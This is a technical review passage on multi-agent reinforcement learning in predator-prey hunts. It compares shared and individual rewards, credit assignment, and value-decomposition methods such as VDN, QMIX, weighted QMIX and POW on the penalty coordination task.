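*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. Instead of a grid, it used a continuous square arena two units wide, in which each agent was a disc 0.1 units across. One, two or three predators had 30 seconds to touch a single prey. Every agent, including the prey, learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values Q-learning would otherwise keep in a table.

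The predators could accelerate 20% more than the prey, the same amount or 20% less. Under shared reward, every predator received 1 when any of them made a capture. Under individual reward, only the predator that made the capture received 1. An agent lost 1 for leaving the arena. The reward rule makes no difference to a lone predator, so there were 15 conditions, three with one predator and 12 with two or three.

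Fast and equally fast predators succeeded in almost every episode under both rules. Even a lone one did so 99% of the time, which left little for cooperation to add. A slow lone predator rarely succeeded, and success rose steeply with the number of slow predators. More predators would have more chances of a capture even if they ignored each other, so Tsutsui and colleagues calculated the success rate to expect from n independent hunters:

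Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

H₁ is the success rate of a lone predator. If it were 10%, two independent hunters would succeed in 19% of episodes and three in 27%. The slow teams did much better than this formula predicted, except for pairs under individual reward.

Beating the prediction does not prove that the predators took different roles, because a prey that is running from one chaser may run into another. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore divided the arena into 40 × 40 cells and mapped how often each agent was in each cell. A predator that chases the prey should have a map similar to the prey's, and one that waits to block its escape should not. The correlations between each slow predator's map and the prey's were as follows:

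| Condition | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predator | 0.95 | | |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 | |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 | |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three, shared reward | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Both predators in a pair chased the prey when they were rewarded individually, but when they shared the reward, one chased and the other spent most of its time in a few places away from the prey's usual paths. In one example, the individually rewarded pair chased the prey for 30 seconds without catching it, while the pair with shared reward, starting from the same positions, caught it in three seconds.

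The predators did not need to reason about each other's intentions to divide roles this way. Tsutsui and colleagues produced similar movements with hand-written rules based mainly on distance. Under these rules, a predator chases if it is the closer one, and one of the two waits near the top or bottom of the arena when it is not.

Three predators did about equally well whether they shared the capture reward or were rewarded individually. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that limited space was one reason. Individually rewarded predators sometimes blocked the prey's escape by using the edge of the arena and the movements of the other chasers. In a crowded arena, standing where others are driving the prey can be a good way for a predator to make the capture itself, so predators may block even without a share in their partners' rewards.

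The comparison has some weaknesses. The ten random seeds in the tests changed the starting positions, so the tests cannot show whether retraining would produce the same roles. Shared reward also doubled or tripled the total reward for a capture, while the penalty for leaving the arena stayed the same. The prey learned too, so each team faced a prey that had adapted to it.

A trial with human players removed this last difference. Ten men in their twenties steered the prey with a joystick for 50 episodes in each of the five slow conditions. Success again rose with the number of predators, although people were easier to catch than the trained prey. The lone predator sometimes stayed in one place in unfamiliar situations, which the teams rarely did. The teams' hunting skill therefore carried over to prey they had not trained with. The trial is weaker evidence about the reward rule, because the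 main statistical tests compared different numbers of predators.

### Three rules for predators that reach the same prey

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* tests three reward rules, "cooperative", "mixed" and "competitive", in a grid game with a stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it finds the prey, and then receives a reward at every step that depends on how many predators have arrived.

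| The study's label | Reward for each predator on the prey | Group total, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × n | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Competitive | 0.05 / n | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The competitive rule is a split reward because the group divides a fixed prize. The total reward grows in proportion to n under the mixed rule and with the square of n under the cooperative rule.

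These labels do not match the usual classes of game. The next table shows the single-step rewards of two predators, A and B, with A's first. The last column is the correlation between their rewards over the four possible outcomes, including the one in which only B is on the prey.

| The study's label | Both on the prey | Only A on the prey | Neither on the prey | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
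| Cooperative | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.05 | +0.41 |
| Mixed | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.05 | 0 |
| Competitive | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.05 | −0.25 |

The cooperative rule does not create a common-payoff game, because a predator that is still searching receives the penalty while its partner receives a reward. The competitive rule creates a mixed-motive game by the usual definitions, not a zero-sum one. The two rewards add up to 0.05 when both predators are on the prey, 0 when only one is, and −0.10 when both are searching. Both predators do better when they are on the prey together than when both are searching, but when B joins A on the prey, A loses 0.025 per step and B gains 0.075.

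Under the "mixed" rule, neither predator's reward for a step depends on where the other is, so their interests are closer to unrelated than mixed. They may still conflict slightly over a whole episode. The study describes episodes as ending when all the predators have arrived, so a predator already collecting 0.05 per step would earn more if its partner took longer to arrive.

The formula in the study's appendix gives a different reward in the mixed setting:

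rᵢ = δᵢ × (−0.05) + (1 − δᵢ) × n^λ × 0.05 × |λ|

The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 in the cooperative setting, 0 in the mixed setting and −1 in the competitive setting. When λ is 0, n^λ is 1 but |λ| is 0, so a predator on the prey receives nothing instead of the 0.05 stated in the text. Without the factor |λ|, the formula matches the text in all three settings. The text also defines δᵢ (delta) as whether predator i has found the prey, but the formula works only if δᵢ is 1 while the predator is still searching. The version published in 2019 has the same formula. With a reward of zero, predators would still have a reason to find the prey, because each step of searching carries a penalty of 0.05, but the advantage of being on the prey over searching would be half as large.

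Other studies also describe a split reward as cooperative. In Dai and colleagues' game, 20 predators hunt ten prey on an 8×8 board, and predators that land on a prey's cell together split the reward. A predator that captures a prey with one partner therefore receives half of what it would receive alone. The predators also receive a small individual reward for getting closer to the nearest prey.

Although their labels are loose, the three rules changed how much the predators communicated. On a 5×5 board, predators sent messages almost constantly under the cooperative rule but rarely under the competitive one. Under the competitive rule, they stopped once they reached the prey, when another predator's arrival would only reduce their reward. The researchers also trained the prey, which could send messages but not move, and earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it. It learned to stay silent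 under all three rules.

The study then kept the mixed rule and trained each predator on either its own reward or the team's average reward. The average is a team reward because every agent receives the same number. The table shows the average number of steps needed to complete an episode, which was limited to 20, 40 and 80 steps on the three boards. The team sizes come from the study's results and the instructions for its IC3Net code, although the appendix gives 5, 10 and 20.

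| Communication | Learns from | 5×5, 3 predators | 10×10, 5 predators | 20×20, 10 predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own reward | 16.5 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| None | Team average | 16.4 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
| Constant | Team average | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| When the agent chooses | Own reward | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| Constant | Own reward | | | 50.2 |

The choice of reward made almost no difference on the two smaller boards. On the largest board, predators that communicated constantly needed 26 fewer steps if they learned from their own rewards. This is the study's cleanest comparison because only the reward differs. Without communication, both kinds of team came so close to the 80-step limit that any effect of the reward would have been hard to see.

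The researchers noticed that predators trained on the team average tended to gather in one place and then search together, which is slow. They argue that the average did not isolate the contribution of each predator's separate exploration. But the team average did better than individual reward in the hardest version of a task at a busy simulated road junction, where cars could neither communicate nor see each other. Training on the team average succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 35% for individual reward.

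### Why a team reward is harder to learn from

The researchers' explanation is an example of the credit assignment problem. Suppose eight predators hunt in separate parts of a large board, and each makes a capture in half of its episodes. One of them tries a new move that raises its capture rate from 0.5 to 0.6. It has to detect this improvement from its rewards.

Suppose a predator tries a new move that raises its average captures by 0.1 per episode. Under individual reward, it is rewarded only for its own captures, which vary by chance. After about 200 episodes with the old move and 200 with the new one, the standard error of its estimate is half the size of the improvement. Under team reward, it receives the total captures of all eight predators. The new move still raises the average reward by 0.1, but chance variation in the other seven predators' captures adds noise. If the predators'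 results are independent, the variance is about eight times as large, so the predator needs about 1,600 episodes with each move to reach the same precision. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them does not help, because it shrinks the improvement and the noise by the same factor.

An individual reward is less noisy than a team reward, but it can omit a predator's contribution to its partner's captures. If a predator's new move blocks an exit and raises its partner's capture rate by 0.1, the predator's own reward does not change, however many episodes it plays. A team reward includes this benefit, but the predator needs many episodes to detect it. The best rule therefore depends on the task. In the search for a motionless prey, a predator contributed mostly by reaching the prey itself, so individual reward omitted little. In the arena of Tsutsui and colleagues, a blocker contributed to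 its partner's captures.

Agents can also stop contributing altogether. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem and traced it to partial observability. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Report on Challenges and Approaches* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned a useful policy, its partner may be discouraged from exploring because doing so disturbs the first agent's performance.

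In a hunt with a team reward of 1 for a capture, one predator could learn to stand still. Predator A might learn to catch the prey alone in 80% of episodes, while B, still moving mostly at random, sometimes gets in the way and reduces the rate to 70%. If B stands still, the rate returns to 80%. B therefore earns more reward by standing still, even if a skilled B would raise the rate to 95%. To discover that, B would have to make several good moves in a row that it has not yet learned, and the longer it stands still, the less experience it gains. If B cannot see A, it may also credit A's captures to its own actions. Under individual reward, B would receive nothing for standing still and would have a reason to keep trying.

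"Lazy" describes B's behaviour, not its motive. Both agents receive the same reward, so B isn't saving effort at A's expense unless it is personally penalised for moving. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) notes that an inactive agent still receives the reward its teammates earn, so the reward alone doesn't reveal which agent is inactive. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

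One remedy is to give each agent the difference between the team's reward and the reward the team would have received if that agent had acted differently. In the example with eight predators, subtracting the second reward would remove the other seven predators' captures and most of the noise. However, the second reward is hard to estimate. Value decomposition avoids estimating it, but assumes that the team's value can be built from a separate term for each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to justify for language models, because the effect of one agent's message depends heavily on context, and that simple estimates of the difference take too much computation for long texts.

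Agents can sometimes learn well despite a noisy signal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites experiments on StarCraft, a combat video game, in which independent learners that shared one policy network and received only the team reward performed as well as methods that estimate each agent's contribution. *Avalon-M1* itself trains every agent in a team of language models on a single collective signal. Sharing a network may help because every agent's experience improves the same policy.

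### When only the acting agent is paid

Individual reward can fail badly when agents depend on each other. In the cooking task *Forced Coordination*, one chef supplies ingredients that the other cannot reach. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) kept the intermediate rewards and the team's total the same and changed only who received them. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit. When only the acting chef received it, the return fell to 0.4 with both reward designs tested, and it fell in every training run. The better design had reached 168 with shared credit, in a longer run. Under individual credit, the number of usable ingredients the supplier passed on fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

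This is a stronger test of whether it matters who receives the reward than giving every predator the full reward, which also changes the total. But this kitchen task requires someone to supply ingredients, whereas a predator can often make a capture without another predator blocking the prey. Individual reward should therefore usually cause a smaller loss in a hunt.

A learning method can sometimes make up for a missing incentive to cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Cooperative Policy Network*, Ryu, Shin and Park (2018) trained three predators to catch a faster prey in a continuous arena with two obstacles. Under shared reward, every predator received 10 for any capture. Under individual reward, only the predator that caught the prey received it. Each predator learns two policies. During training, it acts on the generative cooperative policy, which learns to increase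 the other predators' rewards, so its partners gain experience of hunts in which others support them. After training, it uses only the second policy, which maximizes its own reward.

This method scored higher than the two alternatives with individual reward, but all the methods scored about the same with shared reward. Ryu and colleagues think this is because shared reward produces only weak cooperation. A simpler explanation is that when all predators receive the same reward, increasing a partner's reward and increasing one's own are the same goal, so the second policy is redundant. Because the study compared methods under each reward rule and reported scores relative to an existing method, it is better evidence about the training method than about which rule produces better hunters.

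### Partial sharing and team size

A designer can also choose a scheme between individual and team reward, in which agents share rewards with only some of the others. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compared four reward structures in a navigation task where agents had to reach goals without colliding. The structure with the best success rate and collision count rewarded each agent only once for reaching its goal and shared rewards only among agents that were still active. This fits the idea that rewards from agents that an action cannot affect mostly add noise, although the task was not a hunt.

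Sharma and colleagues let predators add others to the team, and compared giving every predator the full capture reward with dividing one reward equally among them. When every predator received the full 5 for a capture, growing from two predators to ten raised the total from 10 to 50, even if the extra eight did nothing. With equal shares, the total stayed at 5 but each predator's share fell from 2.5 to 0.5. Equal shares therefore give a learner that maximizes its own reward a reason to keep the team small, even though all the predators receive the same amount. A learner that maximizes the team's total loses nothing from the division and only has to weigh extra captures against the reward lost by adding predators.

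Another experiment with equal shares varied the number of prey on a 25×25 board from 20 to 80. Fixed teams of two to four predators did almost as well as possible when prey were scarce but could not exploit larger numbers. Big teams could exploit larger numbers but did poorly when prey were scarce. A team that could choose its own size grew when there were more prey and was competitive with the best fixed team at each prey count. Equal division worked well here because the learning method, value decomposition, optimized the team's total reward.

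*s³* (2026) deals with the same choice in teams of language models that solve problems together. It rewards the whole team for its best answer. If one agent out of four is right, the team gets 1, minus up to a quarter for the amount of text the agents produced. Adding the agents' scores would give 1 if one was right and 4 if all were, so a larger team could get a higher reward without solving more problems. Averaging the scores would give ¼ and 1 in those two cases, which would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately. In a hunt, rewarding the best result would be like giving one reward for a capture no matter how many predators took part, which leaves them free to take different roles.

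These studies often change the reward and the learning method together. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) includes independent learners that receive the team's reward, which separates the effect of sharing the reward from the effect of learning joint actions.

### From opposed to identical rewards in Pong

Researchers can study the range between full conflict and fully shared interests by changing the reward in small steps. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. An independent learner controlled each paddle. The player that missed the ball always lost 1, and the player that scored received ρ (rho), which took nine values from +1 to −1.

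The game is zero-sum when ρ is 1 and common-payoff when ρ is −1, since both players then lose 1 whenever the ball goes out. In between, the reward has a common part of (ρ − 1)/2, which both players receive, and a conflict part of (ρ + 1)/2, which the scorer gains and the other player loses. The table gives results from ten test games after training in six of the settings.

| ρ | Common part | Conflict part | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
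|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −0.875 | 0.125 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 655 | 393 |

Rallies became shorter as ρ fell from 1 to 0, and even at −0.5, where the players' interests were partly shared, they were shorter than in the zero-sum game. They became much longer only at −0.75 and −1, where the players sometimes stood at the top edge and hit the ball straight back and forth indefinitely. The players did not always find this strategy, so the spread in rally length between games was about as large as the averages. A rally of seven hits is weak evidence of cooperation, because skilled opponents also return the ball.

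When ρ was 0 or lower, neither player could gain anything from play, so both avoided starting a new point. They took about 400 frames to serve, which is roughly how long it takes for a random exploratory action to serve the ball by accident. Lowering ρ therefore reduced the conflict between the players but also lowered their combined reward from each point. A predator-prey version could avoid this second effect by keeping the total reward for a capture fixed and changing only how much of it the predators share.

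### What happens if the rule changes after training

In all of these comparisons, researchers trained separate agents for each reward rule. If they keep everything else the same and repeat the training enough times, a difference in behaviour is good evidence that the rule caused it. The comparisons don't show whether the behaviour would persist if the rule changed.

The predators of Tsutsui and colleagues choose their actions from positions and velocities, not from the reward rule, so changing the rule would not affect a trained predator whose learning had been switched off. If a researcher stopped the trained blocker's learning and rewarded only the predator that made the capture, the blocker would go on blocking, which would show only that its policy was fixed. For the same reason, a chaser trained under individual reward would go on chasing under a team reward.

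The second is what happens if learning continues. Once the blocker gets no reward for its partner's captures, its estimates of the value of waiting should fall until chasing looks better, unless blocking also brings it enough captures of its own. A researcher could measure how long the blocking lasts and compare the result with predators that had individual reward from the start. Slow change would not be enough to show a lasting tendency to help, because an agent that explores rarely or learns in small steps will keep any habit for a long time. Better evidence would be a predator that found a different way to help its partner in new hunts where its old movements no longer worked, even when helping meant giving up some of its own reward.

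## Experiments on coordination when all predators share one reward

Predators that share one reward cannot gain at each other's expense, but they can still fail to hunt together. The clearest cases come from a task in which a predator is penalized for trying to catch prey without a partner. Several widely used learning methods score zero on this task, which is also the score of a team that never tries to catch anything.

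### The penalty task

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) introduced the version that most later studies use. Eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10×10 grid. In each step, a predator can move in one of four directions, stay put or try to catch a prey in an adjacent cell. If two predators try to catch the same prey in the same step, they succeed and the team receives 10. If only one tries, the team receives a penalty p, a negative number that researchers vary to make the hunt harder. The prey move at random. Both catchers leave the board along with their prey, so eight predators can make at most four captures, for a maximum score of 40. The episode ends when no predators are left or after 200 steps.

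Each predator sees the 5×5 area around itself. Two predators next to the same prey are never more than two cells apart, so they can always see each other, but neither can see whether the other is about to attempt a catch.

With a penalty of −2, two predators A and B that are next to the same prey face this choice:

| | B tries to catch | B does something else |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to catch | 10 | −2 |
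| A does something else | −2 | 0 |

Each cell holds one number because both predators receive the same reward. The table has two Nash equilibria, one where both predators try and receive 10, and one where neither tries and they receive 0. If neither is trying, a predator that starts to try alone lowers the shared reward by 2. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to a stag hunt. In the usual stag hunt, though, a hunter who goes after a hare loses nothing when the other hunter fails to catch the stag alone, whereas here both predators receive the same penalty for a failed attempt.

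### When trying to catch pays

Suppose that B tries to catch the prey with probability q. If A tries too, its expected reward in that step is

10q + p(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is greater than |p|/(10 + |p|). With a penalty of −2, the threshold is 2/12, so B must try more than one time in six.

The threshold for A's best choice is slightly lower, because the team also loses |p| when A holds back and B tries alone. A's expected reward for holding back is therefore −|p|q, so trying is better if q is greater than |p|/(10 + 2|p|), or one in seven at p = −2.

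| Penalty p | Trying has a positive expected reward if q is above | Trying beats holding back if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| −1.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| −2 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| −4 | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| −5 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

In open space, a predator that acts at random next to a prey tries to catch it 20% of the time, because it cannot move onto the prey's cell and so has five available actions. That is often enough to make trying worthwhile for its partner when the penalty is −2, but not when it is −4 or −5.

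### How exploration teaches predators to stop trying

In Böhmer and colleagues' experiments, the share of random actions, ε (epsilon), fell steadily from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. When there is a penalty, this exploration can lead the predators to learn the wrong behavior.

At first the predators wander at random and are seldom next to the same prey, so most attempts to catch one are made alone and reduce the team's reward by 2. The estimated value of trying falls below that of moving or waiting, and the predators stop trying except when they pick a random action. A predator next to a prey then tries with probability ε/5. This drops below the break-even probability of one in six when ε falls below 83%, after about 9,000 steps. Once ε reaches 5%, a partner tries only 1% of the time, and the expected reward for trying is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.88.

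This is relative overgeneralization. The predators' low estimate of the value of catching is accurate for their current partners, which almost never try. It is too low for what the pair could achieve if both changed together, but the learner has almost no evidence of this left. Two predators next to the same prey now both try by chance in only one step out of 10,000. Any lucky captures from early in training also drop out of the learner's memory, which typically holds only the most recent episodes.

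The predators may also learn to avoid prey altogether. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe teams that crowd into a corner and stop exploring other strategies. Their version adds a small penalty for each step, and its prey try to escape.

### Why combining individual values is not enough

Value decomposition networks, or VDN, learn a value for the team's joint action, but only as a sum of individual terms:

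Q(a, b) = Q_A(a) + Q_B(b)

VDN represents the total value as a sum of one term per predator, so A's switch from holding back to trying must change the total by the same amount whatever B does. In the hunt, the switch raises the reward by 12 if B tries, from −2 to 10, and lowers it by 2 if B does not, so no sum can fit both cases. If A and B choose independently, the closest fit uses the average effect, 12q − 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that B tries. This average is positive only when q is above 1/7, so VDN faces the same threshold as a predator that averages over its partner's behaviour.

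QMIX, a widely used successor to VDN, replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the individual values more flexibly. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) still presents VDN and QMIX as the basic examples of this approach. QMIX's combination must be monotonic, meaning that raising one predator's value can never lower the team's. This lets each predator choose its action separately, as in VDN. It also means that B's action can change how much A's switch affects the team's value, but not whether it raises or lowers that value. In the hunt, A does better by trying than by holding back if B tries, and worse if B doesn't, so QMIX can't represent the table either.

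Huang and colleagues show what this limitation can do with a simpler game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| A chooses 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A chooses 3 | −12 | 0 | 7.9 |

The agents acted completely at random during training, so QMIX was trained on all nine combinations equally often. It still valued the best combination, which pays 8, at −8.1 and chose the one that pays 7.9. This happened because the closest monotonic fit gives all five cells in the first row and column the value −8, the average of 8 and four −12s, and matches the other four cells exactly. The squared errors of this fit add up to 320. The closest monotonic fit that ranked the 8 highest would give every other cell about −5, for a total squared error of about 437.

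*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a version of the matrix that has 0 in place of 7.9. It reports a best fit that values the top combination at −12, with a squared error of 400. But a fit that gives the top combination its true value of 8 and every other combination −6 is also monotonic and has an error of only 288, so an ideal QMIX would choose correctly in this version. The argument does work when the matrix has a second good option, such as the 7.9.

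VDN and QMIX can both represent the right behaviour. Böhmer and colleagues note that individual values can represent any fixed joint policy, and that a predator would always join in a capture attempt if its value for doing so were the highest. But training makes these methods fit the values of all the joint actions they encounter, and the many failures outweigh the few captures.

### What happened at a penalty of −2

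Böhmer and colleagues trained VDN eight times at each penalty. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as their own method. It became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely once the penalty reached −1.5. At −2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all scored zero.

QPLEX, a later method without QMIX's restriction, can represent all the values in the hunt while still letting each predator choose its action separately. But it failed with a penalty of −2 in Rashid and colleagues' tests, and Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, found the same in five runs. Rashid and colleagues suspect that QPLEX has trouble learning certain sets of values. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure more to random exploration, which may take an unreasonably long time to produce enough successful captures to learn from.

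Li and colleagues gave one set of predators the combined observations of the whole team, but in five runs these predators scored above zero only when there was no penalty. Predators with only their own observations did better, though they learned slowly and never reached the best score. Both groups learned by adjusting their policies directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and captures in this version required two predators next to the prey, so the scores are not directly comparable with QMIX's.

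### Learning values for pairs

Böhmer and colleagues' own solution, the deep coordination graph, adds a value for each pair of predators to the individual values:

Q = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) over predators + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) over pairs

A pair's term can be 10 for a joint attempt, −2 for a lone attempt and 0 for no attempt, as the table requires. Eight predators form 28 pairs, each with 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of actions, while all eight together have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. All pairs share one neural network, so a capture by any two predators helps train the values for the other pairs.

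The highest-valued action for one predator depends on what the others choose. To find a good combination, the predators exchange messages for several rounds, each telling the others how much the team could gain from each action the others might take. This makes the predators less independent, because they have to communicate or leave the decision to a central controller.

With every pair connected, the method came close to the maximum score in every run with a penalty of −2. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the predators only in a ring, a line or a star, some runs succeeded and others scored zero. They suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures happened to involve unconnected predators, and the team stopped trying before any connected pair had made a capture. QTRAN, which estimates the value of the whole team's joint action, could also learn the task but needed more training.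 Versions of the coordination graph that did not share a network across pairs also learned slowly.

A second experiment separated this problem from the benefits of communication. One predator could catch a prey alone, but a coin toss at each step decided whether the reward for a catch was 1 or -1. An indicator in one corner showed the result, and only predators in the nearest nine cells could see it. Predators that acted separately could at best herd prey towards the indicator. With a coordination graph, one predator could watch the indicator while the others hunted, and the team scored much higher. A coordination graph can therefore help by sharing information as well as by improving the estimated values of joint actions. In the penalty task, the relevant information is mainly a partner's next action.

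### Giving successes more weight

Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's individual values but changes how much each error counts in training. A second network, without QMIX's monotonic restriction, estimates the values of joint actions. The optimistic version gives full weight to outcomes that QMIX undervalues and a tenth of that weight to the rest. The central version gives full weight to the joint action that currently looks best and to outcomes that appear better.

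A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a predator keeps one running estimate of the value of trying next to a partner, and counts each penalty of −2 at a tenth of its weight. If the partner also tries with probability q, the estimate is positive when 10q exceeds 0.1 × 2 × (1 − q), so the partner has to try only about 2% of the time instead of 16.7%. With Böhmer and colleagues' schedule, random actions alone keep q above that level until ε falls to about 10%, near the end of the 50,000 steps.

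Both versions of weighted QMIX solved the hunt at a penalty of −2, and faster than QTRAN. QMIX failed when Rashid and colleagues added only the second network or only the weights. Shi and colleagues confirmed in five runs that weighted QMIX succeeds at this penalty.

*ReMIX* (Mei, Zhou and Lan, 2023) replaced the two fixed weights with a continuous scale. Its formula gives a joint action more weight the further its estimated value falls below the target, and gives overvalued actions the least. ReMIX learned faster than weighted QMIX at four penalties. At a penalty of −1.5, raising the minimum weight from 0.1 to 0.5 left the team with a worse strategy, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from discounting failures. Mei and colleagues describe a capture reward of 1 instead of 10. If that figure is correct, their hunt is much harsher at the same penalty. At −2, an attempt would have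 a positive expected reward only if a partner also tried more than two times in three.

In the coin-toss hunt, an optimistic learner would come to overvalue catching prey without checking the indicator, because it discounts losses and a good result there may be only luck. In the penalty task, by contrast, a good result means that a partner cooperated, and the partner can learn to do so again.

### Starting with an easier hunt, or exploring differently

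CURO is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts with an easier one. Shi and colleagues first trained QMIX with no penalty, so that predators learned to catch prey together. They then switched to the full penalty and carried over both the learned values and the stored recent episodes. Carrying over the episodes raised scores because they kept successful captures in the training data for a while. Without them, new failures could quickly degrade the learned values.

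With a penalty of −2, QMIX with this curriculum succeeded in the five-run test that ordinary QMIX failed. The curriculum worked because predators started the final hunt with partners that already attempted captures often enough to make joining in worthwhile. It changed neither the final hunt nor QMIX's ability to represent values. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, to use it the designer must know which part of the reward is preventing cooperation and be able to remove it.

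Shi and colleagues then required three predators for a capture and kept the penalty at −2. QMIX, QPLEX and weighted QMIX all failed, and only CURO succeeded. If the team is penalized whenever too few predators try, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if both partners join in more than one time in six. Partners choosing independently would each have to try at least 41% of the time. Two random partners that each try 20% of the time do so together only 4% of the time. But Shi and colleagues also enlarged the board to 16×16 and used 16 predators and 16 prey, which left fewer predators per cell, so the test doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from requiring a third predator.

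Optimistic exploration addresses the same problem by changing which random actions predators take. An exploring predator favours actions that have produced good results at least once, instead of choosing evenly among all actions. If every exploratory action were an attempt to catch, two predators next to the same prey would both try in one step out of 400 at an ε of 5%, compared with one in 10,000 under even exploration. But each would still try only 5% of the time, which is too rarely for VDN at −2. By the simplified calculation, 5% would be enough for weighted learning, so optimistic exploration is likely to work best alongside a method that also changes how predators learn from failures.

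### Recent methods and harsher penalties

Newer studies use penalties as severe as −5, at which even a completely random partner attempts a capture too rarely to make joining in worthwhile. Huang and colleagues refined the weighting idea in a method called POW, first posted in 2024 and since revised. It trains a separate network to recognize joint actions that might be the best. This network can't value any joint action above the team's current choice, so better ones appear tied with it. Training then uses only the current choice and its ties, and repeats the process as the choice improves. In the 3×3 matrix, training first kept the joint actions with payoffs of 8 and 7.9, and later only the one with 8.

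Huang and colleagues report the following average scores from five runs, out of a maximum of 40:

| Method | p = −4 | p = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX or QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, optimistic version | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, central version | 16 | 8 |
| ResQ, which adds a correction for joint actions | 40 | 0 |
| POW added to VDN, QMIX or QPLEX | 40 | 40 |

The averages of 8 and 16 are what one or two perfect runs out of five would produce if the rest scored zero, so they probably do not describe teams that made some captures and missed others. The same all-or-nothing pattern appeared in Böhmer and colleagues' ring, line and star graphs. A single average therefore may not show whether a method hunts moderately well or succeeds only occasionally.

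Weighted QMIX did worse with a penalty of −5 than the simplified calculation suggests. With penalties counted at a tenth, a partner would need to attempt a capture only about 5% of the time for the other predator's attempt to be worthwhile. The calculation covers only predators that already have a partner beside the prey, and leaves out the many solitary attempts and network errors. Larger networks improved weighted QMIX's results in the hunt but left QMIX at zero. POW added about 15–20% to the training time.

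*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much the same pattern for penalties from 0 to −5. All methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, predators trained with older methods stopped trying to catch prey and scored about zero. Weighted QMIX worked only with moderate penalties, and ResQ's results varied widely. The study's new method did best at every penalty level. The best methods can therefore solve the standard eight-predator task, although QMIX, which many studies still use as a baseline, fails at it.

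### What the scores measure

The penalty task mainly measures whether a learning method can find an action that is rewarded only when predators take it together, and value it highly enough to keep choosing it. This is a narrower skill than teamwork in general. In Huang and colleagues' tests, QMIX won 98–100% of battles on two StarCraft maps but scored zero in the hunt. The usual StarCraft rewards do not punish a team for losing its own units. When Shi and colleagues added such a punishment, QMIX and QPLEX failed on all four test maps, weighted QMIX succeeded on one, and CURO succeeded on all four.

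The scores don't measure an agent's willingness to cooperate, because under a team reward the same policies are best for selfish and helpful predators. At −5, adding POW to VDN raised the score from 0 to 40 without changing who received the reward or how much any predator could gain.

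## Direct measurements of coordination in trained teams

A high team score is good evidence of teamwork only if the predators could not have achieved it by hunting separately. This is true of the penalty task but not of hunts that allow solo captures. Some researchers have therefore measured coordination directly by testing whether predators respond to each other or catch more together than they would apart.

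### High rewards with little mutual influence

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, compared three kinds of team in a continuous arena rather than a grid. Three predators hunted one prey with 33% higher acceleration and a 25% higher top speed than theirs, so a lone predator would find it very hard to catch. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same reward.

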